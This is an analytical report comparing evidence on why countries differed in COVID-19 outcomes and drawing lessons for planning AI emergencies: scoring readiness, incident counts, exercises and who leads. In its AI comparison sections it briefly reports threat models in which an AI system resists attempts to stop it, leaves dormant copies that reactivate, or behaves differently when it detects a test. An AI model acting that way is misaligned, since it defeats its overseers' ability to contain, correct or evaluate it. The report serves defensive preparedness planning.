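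Countries had fewer infections if their people trusted the government or one another. Low corruption had a smaller but still significant association with fewer infections. The researchers estimated what would have happened if every country had been at least as trusting as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If the associations are causal, Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and Danish levels of trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). These figures cannot be added together, because the researchers estimated each without allowing for the other.

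I would not base a policy on the 40.3% figure alone, remarkable as it is. Bollyky and colleagues found that people trust one another less in countries with high inequality and corruption, so testing one feature at a time cannot separate trust from the other two. Many countries had no survey data on trust. Even with both kinds of trust included, 60.6% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The researchers found no significant association for government effectiveness, democracy, populism, inequality or trust in science.

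### Why well-prepared countries looked worse at first

Early in the pandemic, countries with high preparedness scores seemed to do worse. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that higher scores correlated weakly with more deaths per million, the opposite of what they had expected. The correlations were 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for WHO's Joint External Evaluation.

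One reason was timing. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries and found that the correlation between index score and COVID-19 death rate changed sign:

| Date | Correlation between score and death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. They had looked successful mainly because the virus had not yet hit them hard. Rankings of similar countries can change too. According to *The aftermath of COVID-19*, a comparison of four Nordic countries, Sweden had by far the highest excess mortality in 2020. Over the whole of 2020 to 2022, Sweden was level with Norway and Denmark, and Finland's excess was twice as high.

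The other reason was that some countries counted a larger share of their deaths than others. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that rich countries had reported 74.6% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa 8.8%. A country with good laboratories therefore looked worse partly because it found more of its cases. When the team used estimated total deaths instead of reported deaths and adjusted for age and income, a 10% higher index score went with 15.7% fewer deaths in the first 100 days after a country's first case. By 300 days the difference was 10.3%, and its uncertainty interval just reached zero.

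This is the best evidence in the index's favour, but it has weaknesses. The estimated totals come from the modelling institute that also supplied Bollyky and colleagues, who used a stricter test over a longer period and found no association. In Ledesma and colleagues' check of how completely countries had counted deaths, the link with the index disappeared when they used excess mortality estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. One of the team, Jennifer Nuzzo, helped to write the index, and another worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

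### Preparedness or wealth

Goldschmidt noticed that income per head predicted excess mortality in Europe about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69, so the index might have been measuring wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 59 countries with unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. They divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies and compared their scores on the 2021 edition of the index.

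| Part of the index | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57.9 | 47.4 | 10.5 |
| Prevention | 50.3 | 42.6 | 7.7 |
| Early detection | 54.0 | 43.2 | 10.8 |
| Response | 51.1 | 42.0 | 9.0 |
| Health system | 54.9 | 43.1 | 11.8 |
| Compliance with norms | 61.2 | 53.8 | 7.4 |
| Risk environment | 76.0 | 59.6 | 16.4 |

Across all 59 countries, those with higher overall scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within each group, the association was weaker and, in most years, not statistically significant.

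The team's model for 2021 predicts excess mortality of 11.6% for advanced economies and 28.3% for emerging ones. Suppose every country had exactly its group's figure, so that preparedness made no difference within either group. On a line through the two group averages, excess mortality would still fall by about 1.6 percentage points for each extra point on the preparedness index. An analyst who ignored income would conclude that preparedness saves lives, although in this example an emerging economy could raise its score by 20 points without preventing any deaths.

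The real data are less clear-cut. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves fewer in each, which makes a modest benefit harder to detect. But scores varied almost as much within the groups as across them, so a large benefit would probably have shown up.

Early detection and risk environment were the only two parts of the index with a significant association in 2021. Early detection includes laboratories and disease surveillance, and it plausibly helps because a government that finds an outbreak sooner has more time to act. Ledesma and colleagues also found a strong association for the detection part of WHO's scheme, though Bollyky and colleagues found none. Risk environment, which contributed most to the predictions, includes government effectiveness, inequality and public trust, and has little to do with pandemic plans.

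The method Jang and colleagues used to rank the parts also tends to place risk environment high. It multiplies each part's estimated effect by how far a country's score lies from the average, and risk environment has the biggest gap between rich and poor countries. The researchers suggest that preparedness may start to help only above some threshold, but they fitted straight lines, which cannot test that idea. They also acknowledge that the parts overlap and that their sample leans towards richer countries.

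### Corruption, the rule of law and state capacity

Many of the possible explanations overlap, so researchers can get different answers depending on which ones they include. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025) tried to avoid making that choice in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*. They sampled from the 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible combinations of 45 candidate explanations, gave more weight to the combinations that fitted the data well, and calculated the probability that each explanation belonged in the model.

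In the analysis of excess deaths in 162 countries in 2020, the rule of law had a probability close to 1, and countries that scored better on it had fewer deaths. In a simpler version of the analysis, control of corruption did almost as well, and the two seemed to substitute for each other. The Global Health Security Index also had a probability close to 1, but countries with higher scores had more deaths. Brown and colleagues suggest that countries at greater risk may prepare more.

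They then added the policies that governments had adopted, such as stay-at-home orders, and the results for institutions barely changed. They take this as a sign that good institutions helped governments carry out their policies well. This is plausible, but they averaged each policy over the whole year, so a government that acted two weeks earlier than its neighbour would have almost the same average. We can therefore learn little from the analysis about whether institutions also helped governments act in time.

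da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2023), in *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries*, got a similar result for 2020, 2021 and 2022, although their main models cover only 131 to 143 countries. Control of corruption, government effectiveness, regulatory quality and the rule of law were so closely correlated that the team combined them into one measure. Countries that scored well on it had lower excess mortality in every period. Political stability and citizens' political voice had no consistent association of this kind.

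It is unclear which of the combined measure's four parts mattered, and the measure may partly reflect wealth, because the team's selection procedure had dropped income from the models. Abdel-Motaal and Chun (2025), in *Governance in Crisis*, adjusted for income and health spending and still found lower mortality in well-governed countries, measuring governance as the average of government effectiveness and regulatory quality. Bollyky and colleagues found no such link for government effectiveness, so the evidence for state capacity in general is weaker than the evidence for low corruption. All these ratings also depend heavily on surveys and expert opinion, and experts may rate governments more highly in countries that are visibly rich.

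### Trust in later years

The association between trust and mortality is less stable. In *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality* (2024), da Silva, Novaes and colleagues found that trust in politicians went with fewer deaths in their 2021 model, but it was not in their final models for 2020 or 2022. Government transparency went with more deaths in 2021, and high unemployment went with fewer in 2020. These last two associations are probably not causal. Misleading results are a common risk when software selects from a long list of variables and the data cover only 81 to 92 countries.

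Whom people trust also matters. *Public health factors help explain cross country heterogeneity in excess death* identifies trust in hospitals as important. Ledesma and colleagues found that trust in health workers' advice went with much more complete case counts, but trust in the government's advice did not.

Kuhbandner and Reitzner (2025), in *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared the 16 German states over three years starting in April 2020. In the third year, excess mortality rose more in states with more trust in institutions. Vaccination rates statistically accounted for this association, and the researchers call for urgent research into possible unintended effects of vaccination or other neglected causes. They acknowledge that their correlations do not establish a cause. They adjusted for earlier mortality, but 16 states are far too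 few to separate the effect of vaccination from everything else that differed between them.

A later rise is also a poor measure of how a state did overall, because a place that avoids deaths early can have a larger increase later and still have much lower excess mortality over the whole period. Kuhbandner and Reitzner's figures imply that first-year deaths were 14.6% above the expected number in Saxony and 2.8% below it in Schleswig-Holstein. By the third year, Schleswig-Holstein had the higher excess, at 8.8% against 6.0%. Over all three years, however, the excess was 9.0% in Saxony and 1.7% in Schleswig-Holstein.

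### Institutions, geography or luck in the elimination countries

Countries that pursued elimination had some of the best results. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 jurisdictions and identified five with an explicit elimination strategy: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Over 2020 and 2021, after adjustment for age, these five averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the other 188 averaged 166.5 more.

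That comparison overstates the benefit of elimination, because the 188 include many poor countries with very high mortality. Compared with Western Europe's average of 27.4, the gap shrinks to about 30 deaths per 100,000, which is still a large benefit. The team left out Iceland and Japan, which other researchers had counted as elimination countries and which also had fewer deaths than expected. This suggests that the team didn't choose its five countries to suit the argument, as readers might suspect given Baker's part in New Zealand's strategy.

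Being an island clearly helped. Four of the five are islands, and islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Among islands that fully closed their borders, longer closures went with lower mortality, but on the mainland there was almost no relationship. Six of the seven places with fewer deaths than expected were islands, including Antigua and Barbuda, which scored only 30 on the Global Health Security Index. But being an island did not guarantee low mortality, as Britain's record shows.

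The evidence on institutions is more limited. Boyd and colleagues had corruption data for only 19 islands. When they took corruption into account, the estimated benefit of each extra day of border closure halved and was no longer statistically significant. Well-governed islands may have both kept their borders closed for longer and done many other things well. König and Winkler (2021), in *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth*, found that characteristics outside a government's control influenced whether it chose elimination.

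Luck mattered most in the timing, because elimination delays infections, and the delay helps much more if a vaccine arrives before the virus spreads widely. Vietnam kept daily cases mostly in single digits until April 2021, according to Goldschmidt, but had more than 13,000 a day by September, after the Delta variant arrived. Australia kept the virus out for longer. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* reports that Australia's cumulative excess deaths rose from 8.7 per 100,000 in December 2021 to 66.0 a year later. Belgium's had reached 309 by then, so Australia had prevented many deaths as well as postponing some.

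Luck also affected where the first wave struck. *Institutions and the uneven geography of the first wave* reports that 41 European regions had excess mortality above 10% in the first half of 2020, while about twice as many had fewer deaths than expected. Some of these differences were between regions of the same country, so national institutions cannot explain them.

Probably much of the reason these countries could attempt elimination was geography, and much of the reason elimination lasted was competent government. The data are too limited to separate the two effects more precisely. They provide little evidence that a corrupt country with long land borders would have got the same results by announcing the same goal.

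### How well the evidence supports each feature

These ratings concern whether a feature reliably went with better results. None of the studies proves that changing it would have saved lives.

| Feature | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low corruption, rule of law | Good | Several teams found it with different methods, though wealth may explain part of it |
| Trust in other people | Fair | Large association with infections, but it overlaps with corruption and inequality |
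| Trust in government | Weak | Smaller association that varies with the year and the question asked |
| Early detection | Weak | Two teams found an association and one did not |
| Government effectiveness | Weak | Hard to separate from wealth and from low corruption |
| Elimination strategy | Good for islands, weak elsewhere | Very low mortality, but in few and unusual countries |
| Overall preparedness score | Unsupported as a predictor | Results change with the period, the data and the adjustment for income |
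| Hospital beds, health spending | Unsupported | No consistent benefit after adjustment |

### Scoring readiness for AI emergencies

The Global Health Security Index shows the danger of judging a government's or an AI company's readiness for an emergency by its documents, such as its safety policy, response plan and list of responsible officials. Assessors will probably start with these because they are easy to collect and compare. But large, rich organisations can afford to write more and better documents, so a score based on them may mostly measure size and wealth. A sensible check is to compare only similar organisations, such as companies with equally capable models, and see whether the higher scorers handle AI incidents better.

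Incident counts can mislead in the same way as COVID-19 case counts. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more AI incidents than one that barely looks. A rating that penalises reported incidents therefore favours the company that knows less about its agents. Raters need an independent estimate of how many incidents each company misses. They could get one by staging harmless incidents and counting how many the company's staff notice.

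The pandemic evidence also suggests that it is worth looking at whether an organisation follows its own rules when doing so means giving something up. The analogy with the rule of law in a country is loose, but raters can check whether a company has ever delayed a release because its policy required it, or whether a ministry has ever used a power it says it has.

Scoring documents is still useful because a low score can point to specific gaps. If a government has not decided who can order a data centre to shut down a model, it should fix that whatever its score. But researchers could test the pandemic index against results in well over a hundred countries, and there is no comparable record of AI emergencies. Until there is, a high score is weak evidence that a government or company would cope.

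## How far a pandemic resembles an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US federal government, uses pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity as models for AI planning because experts in all three fields prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a Chinese standards committee has adopted for AI the four phases (prevention, early warning, response and recovery) that the country already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health incidents.

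Phases this general would suit almost any emergency. More specific lessons need checking one at a time.

### When a lesson carries over

A measure that helped in the pandemic is worth copying only if the mechanism that made it useful is also present in an AI emergency. Border closures helped islands because the virus travelled inside people, who arrived through a few airports and ports where officials could stop them. Closing airports would not stop a stolen AI model, which crosses borders as a file. But a hospital can use the same mechanism by disconnecting its computers from the internet before an attack arrives.

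Lessons can fail to carry over even from one disease to another. Health workers contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003 largely by isolating people with symptoms, which worked because patients rarely infected anyone before falling ill. COVID-19 also spread from people who felt fine. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the country's preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms.

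One objection is that the test is too strict. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that comparisons can supply useful concepts, warnings and bold ideas even when the two fields differ a lot. One such warning comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will also refuse an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Hatz is right that AI need not resemble uranium for this warning to apply, but today's rivals must have the same reason for refusing, so the test applies to warnings too.

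### Nine points of comparison

| Feature | COVID-19 | AI emergency | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Infections doubled within days | From hours for a cyberattack to months for a gradual loss of control | Early action still pays where harm multiplies, but officials may have to authorise the first steps in advance |
| Delay before harm is visible | Weeks between infection and death | None for a power cut, perhaps months for a stolen model | Respond to the dangerous event without waiting to count victims |
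| Expert disagreement | Wide at first, narrower as data arrived | Wide on both the size and the date of the danger | Prefer measures that make sense on several views |
| Who holds the information | Mostly hospitals and public laboratories | Mostly the developers | Arrange access to company data beforehand |
| Adapting adversary | The virus evolved but could not plan | Attackers, and perhaps the AI system itself, can work around the response | Do not expect a measure that worked once to work again |
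| Switching off the source | Impossible once it had spread | Possible while one company runs the model, much harder once copies spread | Be ready to shut down early, and protect models from theft |
| Who must comply | Nearly everyone | A few firms for a shutdown, thousands of organisations for a software repair | Lessons on public compliance matter more for repairs than for shutdowns |
| Time to respond | Weeks | Minutes to weeks | Leave only the slower cases to committees |
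| Historical record | Earlier epidemics, then results from about 200 countries | Many incidents, few or no emergencies | Borrow mechanisms, not estimates of how much a measure helps |

The first two rows together explain why acting early mattered so much in the pandemic. Suppose infections double every four days and deaths occur 20 days after infection. By the time people die, infections have doubled five times, so there are 32 times as many new infections each day as when those people were infected. An AI emergency is similar if the harm multiplies, as it would with an agent that copies itself. If a model instead gives a terrorist one useful answer, speed still matters, but because the police have limited time to find the person.

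Some AI emergencies could also grow far faster than any epidemic. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, describes WannaCry, malware that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. If it had started from one machine and spread at a steady rate, infections would have doubled about every 80 minutes. A virus whose cases double every four days would need 70 days to infect as many people. In January 2020 WHO's emergency committee took eight days from its first meeting to recommend declaring an emergency, by which time an attack like WannaCry would be over.

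Other AI emergencies would be slower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, an interview about loss of control, borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." If someone used AI to make and release a contagious pathogen, the result would be a pandemic, so most of the lessons about handling pandemics would apply directly.

Information is also harder to piece together in an AI emergency than it was in the pandemic. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of rules for raising the alarm, partly modelled on WHO's, to ten AI incidents. The rules were reliable for sudden, severe events. They were less reliable for harm that builds up from many small cases, and for cases where a developer sees its model help with a weapon but cannot see the harm because it happens elsewhere. Disease agencies can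 add up scattered cases because a laboratory test shows that the patients have the same virus. Officials have no equivalent test to show that a hundred unusual events at different AI companies have the same cause.

The row on adversaries probably shows the biggest difference. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from the adversarial kind, in which a system works against attempts to stop it. Automatic cut-offs suit the accidental kind, which ends when someone breaks the connections between the systems. Against an adversarial system, responders need a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. Even a contained system might leave dormant copies that become active when the restrictions end. The pandemic is a fair guide to the danger of lifting restrictions, since infections also rose again when governments relaxed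 too early. But it offers little guidance on an opponent that notices what the government is doing. Unlike a virus, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being studied. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes their behaviour in tests less informative.

Governments have a big advantage with AI because someone can often switch the source off, though how long this remains possible depends on the case. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, and that outsiders can modify open models with little oversight. Developers also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

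### Krakovna's argument and the replies

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made an early and influential case for using the pandemic as a model in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A "slow takeoff" is a gradual rise of advanced AI. Krakovna uses a definition in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow version means growth of about 19% a year for four years.

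A gradual rise of AI could let institutions learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. Governments did not adapt what they had learned from SARS to a virus with different properties. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna concluded that without more competent institutions, a gradual rise of AI might not be much safer than a sudden one.

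Several readers disagreed. One thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, whereas everyone would notice AI gradually taking over economic work. Krakovna partly accepted this, and suggested that the response in 2020 was the better model for a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 was more like a slower one. Krakovna also doubted that people would be alarmed by what they noticed, since someone with a helpful household robot might take its good behaviour as proof that the worries were overblown.

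Another critic pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be quick enough if AI allowed years for each decision. The critic also expected the basic causes of AI misbehaviour to change little as systems grew stronger, so developers could study them early and prevent the worst failures. With pandemics, governments can only lower the odds and then limit the damage. This difference is a good reason to be more hopeful about preventing AI emergencies, but it helps little once prevention has failed and an emergency response begins.

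*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay from June 2020, is more optimistic about the same events. It collects predictions by government scientists and people worried about AI, many of whom expected weaker measures or less compliance than occurred. It argues that governments and the public react strongly once a danger is close. That may well be true, but even a strong reaction helps only if it comes early enough to work.

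The later stages of the pandemic mostly supported Krakovna's view. In a follow-up comment, Krakovna noted that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant even though the value of acting early was well known by then. Canada and Britain introduced travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But Krakovna thought governments generally responded faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. Institutions seem to improve with practice, at least when the new threat resembles the last one.

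Lawmakers have heeded warnings about AI somewhat better than Krakovna's argument would suggest. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's rules on reporting serious AI incidents took effect in January 2026 and Europe's in August, and New York's are due to follow in January 2027. Legislators passed all three without waiting for a catastrophe. But Gomez and colleagues found that the Californian and European rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred, so some of the most useful warnings would go unreported.

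The hope of having years for each decision now seems less realistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the cyber threats that followed Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, as preparation for the next generations of such threats, which it forecasts for the "coming months and years". Experts are also no closer to the timely agreement that Krakovna doubted they would reach. According to Mengesha and colleagues, expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive still differ by orders of magnitude.

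Krakovna's argument is weakest in judging institutions mainly as a group. Krakovna acknowledged that governments varied a lot in how they handled the warnings, but based the conclusion on the majority that failed. Someone designing a response to an AI emergency would learn more from the governments that acted in time.

### Nuclear accidents, bank failures, malware and disaster relief

Wilkinson and colleagues compare COVID-19 with the 2007–08 financial crisis and WannaCry, and refer more briefly to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. They judge the pandemic the worst model, describing it as the "failure mode" that AI governance must avoid. But they were asking which crises lead to lasting rules, especially international ones. A response can save many lives without producing a treaty, so their verdict does not make the pandemic a worse source of lessons on limiting harm. The pandemic is also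 the best guide to asking a whole population to change its behaviour for months, which none of the other three crises involved.

**Finance** is a better comparison where many organisations depend on a few large firms. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the reforms after 2008 to a crisis that hurt all the major economies at once and spread in ways experts understood, and to existing institutions with the authority to act fast. They chose only three cases, so their study cannot show that reform requires all of these conditions. One of the reforms still passes the transfer test well. Regulators now score banks on their importance to the world's financial system, and a score above a threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. This addresses the risk that one firm's failure will spread to those that rely on it. Technology companies create the same risk, as a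 faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 when it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Gruetzemacher also uses stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, as one model for dealing with accidental loss of control. The comparison is less useful for deliberate attacks, because a central bank can calm a panic by lending money but cannot stop an attacker that way.

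**Nuclear safety** is a better comparison for controlling large facilities and their equipment. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, requires substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. These conditions fit a huge data centre much better than a model anyone can download. Chernobyl is also a good precedent for international agreement after an accident. It led to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, partly because countries could already negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, Hatz's review repeatedly finds that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that governments lack a shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

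Past cyberattacks are the closest match for the first hours of a fast-moving AI attack. WannaCry hit about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Private firms led the initial response with the new National Cyber Security Centre, mostly through informal contacts, and by the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web address. Responders to an AI-driven attack would probably also depend on outside experts and on local staff who can act without waiting for a minister. They may not be as lucky, since an attacker who adapts would not leave the same weakness in the next version.

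WannaCry also shows an overlap between cybersecurity and public health, since software patches, like vaccines, protect people only if they are used. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

Disaster relief is a better comparison than a pandemic for coordinating organisations that no single government commands. After a poor international response to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, aid organisations adopted a "cluster" system, in which a designated agency leads the work in each sector, such as health, shelter or telecommunications. Each cluster prepares capacity and procedures in advance. An AI emergency that disrupts hospitals, banks and phone networks in several countries would raise the same question of who leads in each sector. The comparison is less useful for containment, because relief agencies deal with a disaster's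 effects and do not have to stop its cause.

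## Plans, exercises and who is in charge

Relief agencies know before a disaster which of them will lead on shelter or health care. A government's emergency plan should likewise set out which ministry leads on what, and who takes over if the responsible minister is ill. It should also include options that officials have worked out in enough detail to carry out within a week, and list the stocks each one needs, such as masks and laboratory supplies in a pandemic, or perhaps clean backups and spare computers for hospitals in an AI emergency.

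The plan also needs triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that start a stated action or review. "Convene ministers within two hours if a developer cannot stop its agent" is a better trigger than "Convene ministers if things get worse", which always leaves room to argue that things are not bad enough yet.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that Britain had plenty of plans, but for the wrong pandemic. In the planners' worst case, influenza made half the population ill and killed 2.5% of those people, or about 840,000, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* Planners concentrated on coping with influenza because they did not expect to contain it, so Britain had no system for testing, tracing or quarantining large numbers of people. Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control,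 considered a few hundred cases "large scale".

Some of this is forgivable, because influenza was the most predictable threat, and Hallett agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But she criticised planners for focusing on influenza to the exclusion of everything else, even though two coronaviruses, SARS and the deadlier MERS, had already caused outbreaks abroad. In 2005, a British health agency had concluded from SARS that contact tracing and quarantine could control such an outbreak without a vaccine or a rapid test.

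Australia's plans ruled out closing schools, closing the border and supervising quarantine because planners thought the public would not tolerate these measures, but governments used all three early in the pandemic. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the inquiry panel repeatedly heard that closing the border was the most important decision. However, officials had to invent the exemption process as they went, and many citizens were stranded overseas. Officials also designed the main wage subsidy during the crisis, and people lost jobs because of the delay.

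In both countries, planners had dropped an option before anyone examined it properly. AI planners risk making the opposite mistake to the British one by assuming that they can always stop a dangerous model, which would leave them with nothing ready for when they cannot. Gruetzemacher argues that the possibility of failing to stop a model calls for investing now to reduce what an AI system could attack.

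No government can write a separate plan for every possible disease or AI failure. The Australian panel proposed a general plan with modules for particular threats and settings. This seems right for AI too, since a hospital needs much the same backups whether a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent has disabled its computers.

### Exercises whose lessons nobody carried out

British officials rehearsed for a coronavirus in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and the exercise produced 12 actions. One was to write a briefing paper on South Korea, and another was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Hallett found that the health department never assigned the actions to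 anyone, and that nobody finished either of those two.

Exercise Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 people rehearsing an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. Its report concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. A ministerial committee discussed the exercise in February 2017, but nobody mentioned that conclusion, and the committee never met again. A board that was supposed to act on the lessons did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

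Many of the people who would have to carry out the plans never heard the results. Only 8 of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Exercise Cygnus. The association representing English councils obtained the Cygnus report in 2020, after another body went to court. It did not know about Exercise Alice until 2022.

Cygnus also began in the seventh week of its imaginary pandemic, too late to reveal that a country has no means of containing the disease in the first week. Its designers made the same assumption as the planners, so the exercise could not expose it.

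Before COVID-19, Australia had last fully tested its disease arrangements across levels of government in 2008. In 2017, a team led by WHO rated the health system's emergency preparedness as high, but a smaller exercise the next year found that a "very significant or near-existential crisis" would overwhelm existing arrangements. Nobody told the responsible minister about this until the pandemic had begun.

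Hallett wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of any emergency exercise and an action plan within six months. She also wants outside experts to challenge the design. These improvements are inexpensive, but the British board also had a work plan with deadlines, and it missed them. Publication is probably the most useful part, because it lets outsiders notice when a deadline is missed. The Australian panel wants the new Australian Centre for Disease Control to help review preparedness every two years.

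### Countries that remembered earlier outbreaks

Taiwan set up a permanent national health command centre after SARS. It activated its epidemic command structure on 20 January 2020, the day before it confirmed its first case, so ministries did not have to negotiate who would coordinate them. Hallett notes that Taiwan could quickly expand testing, identify within days people who might have been exposed, and make them quarantine. South Korea had built a network of public and private laboratories after MERS and could detect cases in January.

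Martin, Kan and Fink compared Singapore, Britain, Italy, Germany and Australia, and credited Singapore with an "alert-to-danger mentality" in both government and the wider culture. They found that success also depended on people knowing their roles while having room to adapt. They also list good relations between central and local government, which a written plan cannot create quickly.

It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from organisation and how much from memory of recent outbreaks. People who have lived through a frightening outbreak are more likely to take the next alarm seriously. In a country without that experience, a command centre might become another board that stops meeting. Singapore was alert but still overlooked the danger in its migrant workers' dormitories.

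### Who was in charge in the pandemic

Sweden's government led firmly on the economy but not on the disease. Under the country's "principle of responsibility", each ministry handles the effects of a crisis in its own area and does not accept another ministry's authority there. The government had moved its crisis secretariat from the Prime Minister's Office to the Ministry of Justice, where it could not get information directly from the health agencies. Sweden's COVID-19 commission thought this weakened the government's ability to lead. A separate coordination group sometimes met daily but had no power to make decisions.

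The consequences were clearest in testing. Arguments over who was responsible and who would pay helped to delay large-scale testing until the first wave was over, a delay the commission called a "complete failure". Meanwhile, the government and its allies in parliament agreed an emergency budget on 11 March 2020. The comparison is imperfect, because handing out money is politically easier than closing restaurants. But the same ministers were working under the same constitution, and the commission concluded that they could also have overcome the obstacles to leading the response to the disease.

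Rival parties share power in Northern Ireland's Executive, and their ministers fell out over restrictions in autumn 2020. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) quotes Hallett's verdict that decision-making there was "chaotic and infected by political machination". Hallett recommended a review that could give the first minister, deputy first minister and head of the civil service more powers in an emergency.

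In London, the prime minister and a small circle of ministers and advisers often made decisions before the full Cabinet could discuss them. Hallett criticised this sidelining of the Cabinet in her second report. The Welsh Cabinet was much more involved and made most decisions by consensus.

Australia created the National Cabinet, in which the prime minister met the leaders of the states and territories. It replaced slower forums and helped them act together in March 2020, but its members kept their own legal powers and their policies diverged later that year. They also struggled to agree on how to end the restrictions. They published a plan in July 2021 but had to raise its adult vaccination target from 70% to 80% a month later because of the Delta variant.

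Even a government with clear leadership can be too busy to think ahead. Witnesses told the Australian panel that "the plane was being built while it was flying". New Zealand's royal commission proposed a permanent strategic function at the centre of government, so that some people would plan for the next few months while others handled the current outbreak.

### Whether centralising decisions helps

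Sweden and Northern Ireland make a good case for giving one person or body the final say. Denmark's record is more mixed. Its prime minister concentrated power and imposed restrictions quickly in March 2020, but in November a small committee of ministers decided to have all the country's farmed mink killed, and the government announced this before it had legal authority to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected areas. Britain's inner circle was slow despite its power, failing to use the authority it already had in February 2020.

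Involving more ministers did not consistently lead to better results across the four British governments. Wales, where the Cabinet was actively involved, did worse in autumn 2020 than Scotland, where the first minister took many decisions with a small group outside the full Cabinet. Four cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but good procedure did not guarantee a good result in Wales.

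Centralising decisions helps most when disagreement over who may decide causes delay. It does little when leaders misjudge the danger, and it can make their misjudgment worse by excluding people who would object. Governments can reduce this risk by giving one person the decision and requiring that person to hear from a named critic before deciding, which could be a ten-minute phone call in an emergency lasting hours.

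### Who would lead in an AI emergency

The likely leads below are inferences from what each body already does, since an emergency could involve several of them at once.

| Place | Likely lead | Others with a claim | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | White House, through the National Security Council | Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy, the FBI | Who runs the response if there is no attacker |
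| UK | Cabinet Office, with the science department | National Cyber Security Centre, AI Security Institute, Home Office | When the lead passes from one to another |
| EU | National governments | European Commission's AI Office, cyber agencies | Who decides if the company, servers and victims are in different countries |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, under the central leadership | Emergency management, public security and industry ministries | Who takes over if an incident spreads beyond one company's service |

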